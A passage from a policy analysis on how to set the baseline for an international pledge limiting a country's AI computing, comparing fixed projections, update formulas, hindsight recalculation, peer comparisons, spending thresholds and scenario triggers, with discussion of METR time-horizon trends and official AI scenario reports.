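Suppose foreign governments then restrict chip sales, and growth slows to 1.5 times a year. The country reaches only about 338 units (100 × 1.5³), so it keeps its pledge without effort and the pledge has no effect.

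Suppose instead that the chips arrive as expected, but researchers find a method that needs only a quarter of the computing for the same result. The country stops at 600 units, which do what 2,400 did before. The pledge still limits the country's computing, because without it the country would have had 800 units and the same method. But if other governments accepted 600 because they thought anything above it was dangerous, the pledge no longer keeps the country below the level they considered dangerous. With the new method, 150 units are as good as 600 were, and a country that doubles its computing every year passes 150 about seven months after signing.

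If both shocks happened, 338 units would do the work of 1,350 old ones. The country would have far fewer units than its limit allows, but they would do far more work than the 800 old units it originally expected.

The table compares five designs for the baseline.

| Design | Verdict after the chip controls | Verdict after the new method | Facts only developers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection with a review date | 462 units below the baseline, unless a review corrects it | 200 units prevented | None, if outsiders can count the chips |
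| Re-estimation by an agreed rule | Limit falls to 253, preventing 85 units | 200 prevented, or a new limit of 150 if the rule includes efficiency | Efficiency of unpublished methods |
| Recalculation afterwards | Nothing prevented | 200 prevented, worth 800 old units | Efficiency, and computing used per task |
| Comparison with similar countries | 462 below them, or level if the controls hit them too | A quarter below them | Strength of unreleased models, if the comparison is with the frontier |
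| Scenarios with agreed signs | Limit falls to 253 | Switch to testing models | Depends on the signs |

### A fixed projection with a review date

The projection of 800 can stand until a date when the parties reconsider it. Companies know the limit from the day of signing and can plan their data centres around it. The government can't loosen the limit partway through by issuing a new forecast, the way Mexico did with its climate pledge in 2020.

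Without a review, analysts would compare 338 with 800 and credit the country with 462 units of restraint, even though foreign governments caused all of it. A review after 18 months would find 184 units instead of the projected 283. The reviewers would have to guess how long the controls will last. The country would reach 338 units if the controls stay, or 520 if foreign governments lift them at once and doubling resumes. Both figures are below 600, so the reviewers could be fairly confident that the limit no longer constrained anyone, but choosing a new one would be harder.

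The country also has a reason to exaggerate its projection before signing. If it forecast growth of 2.2 times a year instead of 2, the same 25% cut would give it a limit of 799, almost exactly what it expected to build without any pledge. An independent forecaster would make this harder, though 2.2 is well within the range that honest forecasters might choose.

How often to hold reviews has already been a practical problem for the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its first edition appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues had decided that a yearly report was too slow because significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks, so they issued the first of two shorter "Key Updates" (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management,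 followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026.

In the first update, published 13 months after OpenAI announced o1, Bengio and colleagues told governments that recent gains had come mainly from reasoning training and extra computing at inference, and less from larger models. They also reported that the best model's time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours, although a change in its tasks accounts for some of the increase.

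These updates summarise evidence and set no limits, so nobody had much to gain by delaying them. A review that could leave a country with a quarter fewer chips would probably take longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models under human direction, warns that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators in real time, an approach it compares to quantitative finance.

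### Re-estimation by an agreed rule

The parties could instead agree on a formula and apply it every year. For a pledge to stay 25% below the baseline, it might be

$$L_t = 0.75 \times C_t \times g_t^{\,3-t}$$

*C* is the country's computing after *t* years, *g* is the factor by which it grew over the previous year, and *L* is the new limit for the end of the third year. One year after the chip controls, the country has 150 units of computing, 1.5 times as many as a year earlier. The formula gives a forecast of 338 units and a limit of 253, so the pledge prevents 85 units instead of none. Nobody has to renegotiate the pledge or argue about whether the controls will last. The EU's Market Stability Reserve works on the same principle.

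But this rule goes wrong as soon as the country complies. The country slows its growth to 1.3 times a year so that it will finish at 253 units, and after two years it has 195. Officials applying the formula then take 1.3 as the country's natural growth rate, forecast 253 for the final year and set a limit of 190. Because the country slowed down, its new limit is lower than what it already has.

A government that foresees this has an incentive to do the opposite. Without chip controls, it could buy enough in the first year to reach 220 units instead of 200. The formula would then give a limit of 799, as if the government had exaggerated its forecast before signing.

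The rule would work better if *g* came from something the country can't easily influence, such as the growth of computing in countries without a pledge. Measuring growth over several years would also reduce the effect of a single year of heavy buying, but it would make the rule slower to adjust to a real break. Forecasters face the same trade-off when they choose how much old data to keep.

The formula counts only computing, so the new method doesn't affect the limit. Adjusting for efficiency would divide the limit of 600 by four, to 150. After a year of doubling the country has 200 units, so it would have to switch off a quarter of its chips. Governments might well agree to such a rule in principle and abandon it the first time it applied.

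They would also have to agree on how fast efficiency improves. Over three years, the estimated rates of 2.7 and 2.1 times a year compound to gains of about 20 and 9 times, so the choice of study would change the limit by more than a factor of two. Neither estimate would include the gain from a method that a company keeps secret.

Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind doubt that regular updates are enough even for compute thresholds. They think updates would work if better pre-training algorithms were the only change. But developers keep adding new ways to use compute, and researchers know little about how much each contributes or how they interact. For example, Microsoft used about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget to generate synthetic data with a stronger model. Moonshot used models to build training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.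 A formula written before these methods existed would not account for them.

### Recalculation from what actually happened

Analysts who wait until the three years are over can use real figures in place of forecasts. Suppose the country's largest training runs grow in step with its total computing. A rough measure of what its best models can do is then

$$K = T\,e\,i^{0.7}$$

where *T* is the computing available for training, on the country's original scale of 100, *e* is the gain from better methods since signing, and *i* is the computing used at inference on each task, relative to the amount at signing. The exponent is Ord's rule of thumb for trading inference against training, which holds only over a limited range.

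After the chip controls, *T* is 338 with or without the pledge, so the analysts correctly conclude that the pledge prevented nothing. After the new method, *e* is 4, and *K* is 2,400 with the pledge and 3,200 without it. The analysts can report that the pledge cut the total by a quarter, but that the total still ended at four times the level the negotiators had in mind. If developers also used ten times as much inference on their hardest tasks, *K* with the pledge would rise another fivefold, to 12,000. Leaving out inference could therefore cause a larger error on those tasks than ignoring the new method.

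This calculation assumes that developers would have found the method anyway. If they found it because the limit had made chips scarce, then without the pledge, the country would have had 800 units and the old method. The pledge would then have tripled what its developers could do, from 800 to 2,400. The final figures alone aren't enough to determine which account is right, and the same problem arises in judging whether export controls made Chinese developers more efficient.

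Hindsight can also make a sensible agreement look foolish. Suppose that on the day of signing, both sides gave the chip controls an even chance of working, so the pledge would prevent either nothing or 200 units, an average of 100. A later finding that it prevented nothing doesn't show that the other side gave up too much for it. To judge that, analysts need the probabilities people held at the time, so somebody has to write them down before the outcome is known. Publishing the formula before the results are in also helps, because anyone who already knows the result can pick the adjustments that make it look better.

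Missing data is a more basic obstacle. Outsiders can estimate *T* from company accounts, customs records and satellite images, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. They can measure *e* only for published methods. Only the companies know how much inference they use internally and how much AI speeds up their research. Sarma and colleagues say that the leading laboratories are best placed to track this and should start now, in formats they could later share. They expect each company to hesitate to go first, because its rivals would gain and regulators might react, and they suggest industry commitments or a government-run exchange of information. Giving evaluators access doesn't make the figures public, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

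Recalculation also comes too late to prevent harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be unable to act on it by the time it is clear. Recalculation is most useful for settling disputes about an old pledge and choosing the starting point for the next one.

### Comparison with similar countries

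Analysts can avoid forecasting altogether by looking at countries that made no pledge:

$$B = C_0 \times \frac{P_3}{P_0}$$

Here *C*₀ is the country's computing at signing, *P*₀ and *P*₃ are the average computing of similar countries at signing and three years later, and *B* is the baseline. Changes in chip prices or investment affect the similar countries too, so the baseline reflects these changes without a forecast. If the foreign controls cover the whole group, the other countries also grow by 1.5 times a year, and *B* is 338, the correct figure. If the controls single out the country with the pledge, the others reach 800, and analysts again credit it with 462 units of restraint it never exercised.

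The new method reaches every country, so it leaves the comparison unchanged. The country is still a quarter below the others, as it promised, but all of them now get four times as much capability from their computing, and no unaffected country remains to compare them with. Kumar and Manning's steady count of models under a moving compute threshold has the same weakness, because it wouldn't show that the models had become more capable.

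Similar countries are also hard to find at the frontier. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, states that only American and Chinese developers have the means to build human-level AI within five years. That leaves each country with only the other for comparison, and the United States controls China's chip supply.

The countries in the comparison may also react to the pledge. If a similar country buys the 200 units of chips that the pledging country doesn't, it ends with 1,000 units instead of 800. The gap between the two is then 400, twice the pledging country's real reduction, although their combined computing is the same as it would have been without the pledge.

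### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Much of the trouble with the new method comes from counting compute at all. Epoch AI and its coauthors suggest, as one option, that policymakers could regulate organisations, which would avoid arguments about which compute counts towards a model. They don't propose a threshold. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold.

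Suppose the invented country regulates every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and its largest developer spends $2 billion. Under the chip controls, that money buys fewer chips, but the rules still apply unless the developer halves its budget. After the new method, the same budget buys four times as much capability, and the developer is still covered. A spending test would also have continued to cover OpenAI when GPT-5's training run shrank, because the company's projected research spending was still rising.

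A spending threshold identifies which developers to regulate, but it doesn't measure how much a pledge prevents. Governments would still need a baseline for the number of developers above the threshold or for what those developers would have built. The threshold would also become outdated, like any other fixed number. If spending doubled every year, a developer now spending an eighth of the threshold would reach it in three years.

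A revenue test misses a well-funded company that sells nothing yet. A spending test is closer to the source of the risk, but a company can spread its spending across subsidiaries or have a partner buy the chips, and only the company knows how much of it goes to research. DeepSeek could fall above or below almost any plausible threshold, depending on whether the definition counts only V3's final training run or all the chips the company reportedly had. A small firm can also improve an open-weight model cheaply enough to stay below all these thresholds, as DeepSeek's distillation experiments showed.

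### Scenarios with agreed signs for switching

Negotiators can also write several baselines into an agreement and specify what evidence would trigger a switch between them. The invented country might start with the 800 baseline and its limit of 600. If it has fewer than 130 units after six months, the parties would switch to a lower baseline and a limit of 253. That threshold lies between the 141 units the original projection gives for that point and the 122 that growth under the controls would give. The agreement could also require developers to submit new models for testing before release if independent evaluators confirm that a model matches last year's best with a quarter of the training compute.

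This approach lets the parties agree beforehand on a different kind of response, whereas a formula can only change the number in the pledge. That way, they don't have to order a country to switch off its chips.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use triggers like these in their planning. Two of their examples are an AI system that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would mean rethinking plans that assume slow progress. Outsiders could in principle check the first, though they would need longer tests than METR's. Checking the second depends on what laboratories disclose. It also requires a definition of "half", because half the code, half the working hours and half the decisions are very different amounts of automation.

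Official scenarios so far don't include such signs. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Its precedent for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at around 500 knots after 1960. Its precedent for a slowdown is the discovery of antibiotics, which became harder once researchers had found the easy ones.

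The table shows the assumption behind each scenario for software tasks. All start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. The paper gives the first two results, and the other two follow from its assumptions.

| Scenario | Assumed growth of the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days, apparently of 24 hours |
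| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | About 700 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 100 years of one person's work |

The authors call the 10% in the last scenario "relatively arbitrary". With 3% instead, the same capabilities would arrive in about 2034, and with 30% in 2027.

Hobbs and colleagues present the scenarios as a baseline for policy but give no probabilities, because they say the evidence can't support any. A government that used all four scenarios to judge a pledge would get up to four different answers. The scenarios also include the effects of policy, since government action is one possible cause of a stall. An analyst can't measure a policy's effect against a baseline that may already include that policy. GO-Science avoids this problem for British policy by leaving out UK government action.

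The range of the OECD scenarios proved too narrow almost at once. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%, to about 3.5 hours. From that starting point, all four scenarios put the horizon at 7 to 8 hours in April 2026, because even the accelerating one begins with a doubling time of about 7 months. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, was at least 16 hours. This made the stall scenario's ceiling obsolete with four years of the forecast left. A stall remains possible, though it would now start from a much higher level, and the paper mentions that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. If a trigger for revision had been agreed in advance, such as two models measuring above 8 hours, users would have known when to replace the figure.

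None of the five scenarios that GO-Science published in June 2026 includes a stall in AI progress. Even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in the slowest scenario progress slows only after 2028. The five scenarios replaced a set that the office developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. In the revision, experts used their judgement to lower one scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 on a five-point scale, so that it would represent a slowdown, and to add an entirely new scenario. The office advises departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which scenario is unfolding, but leaves the answer to them.

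Departments can also drop the scenarios they find less useful. The Department of Health and Social Care kept three of the five, all with advanced AI, because it wanted to study how the health system would use the technology. That is reasonable for its purpose, but if progress slows, the department will have no scenario to switch to.

Agreed signs would fix some of this, but the parties would argue about whether a sign had appeared. A country facing a lower limit would dispute the count of its chips, so somebody independent would have to decide. No list would cover every shock, either. Negotiators in 2023 would have included tighter chip controls, which the United States had already begun, but few would have thought of reasoning models.

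### The case for extrapolating anyway

Some analysts think these methods add little to a long trend line with a realistic margin of error. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's trend more than its latest point. If the exponential continues, it hardly matters whether the best model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16, since at a doubling time of seven months the difference is about three months of progress. Fox accepts that the margins of error are growing and that breakthroughs such as reasoning models are hard to anticipate.

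The alternatives have a poor record. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data failed within weeks, and the International Energy Agency spent two decades predicting that solar growth was about to level off. Expert surveys haven't been more reliable. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer in a year. Rewording the question could shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing do have predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware, and Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year has held up well.

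Extrapolation does badly when analysts use one slope and ignore its uncertainty. GO-Science reports that time horizons double about every seven months, but also that they rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. An analyst who started from 4 minutes and used the seven-month figure would have predicted about 40 minutes for February 2026.

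A range does much better. In March 2025, METR suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months. An analyst who considered doubling times of 3.5 to 7 months plausible and started from GPT-5's revised horizon of 3.5 hours would have predicted 6 to 12 hours for February 2026 and 8 to 17 hours for April. METR's estimates were about 12 hours and at least 16 hours. Both are near the top of the predicted ranges, so the predictions were still a little low, but they were more useful than the four much more elaborate OECD scenarios.

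Even simple extrapolations need care with units. Fox expects horizons to reach a week in 2028 and a month in 2029 if they keep doubling every seven months from 12 hours. Those dates fit a calendar week of 168 hours. METR counts working time, with about 167 hours in a month. On that measure, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028.

For the invented pledge, a range would have been more useful than the single figure of 800. If the country's computing could plausibly multiply by anything from 1.5 to 2.5 each year, it would reach between 338 and 1,563 units. Negotiators would have known before signing that a limit of 600 might prevent nothing, or might prevent more than 900 units. A limit of 253 would constrain the country even at the slowest rate. But the country might refuse to sign, because it would have to give up more than two-thirds of its expected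 computing if the growth rate turned out to be 2 after all. Negotiators would still have to choose between the limits, but with the range, the other side could judge what a limit of 600 is worth before offering anything in return.

No margin of error on the computing forecast would have accounted for the new method. The country could reach exactly 800 units without a pledge and exactly 600 with one, and the new method would still let those 600 do the work of 2,400. If a pledge is meant to limit what models can do, analysts have to extrapolate capability as well as computing. Capability measurements are less certain, and the capability trend has already changed slope at least once.
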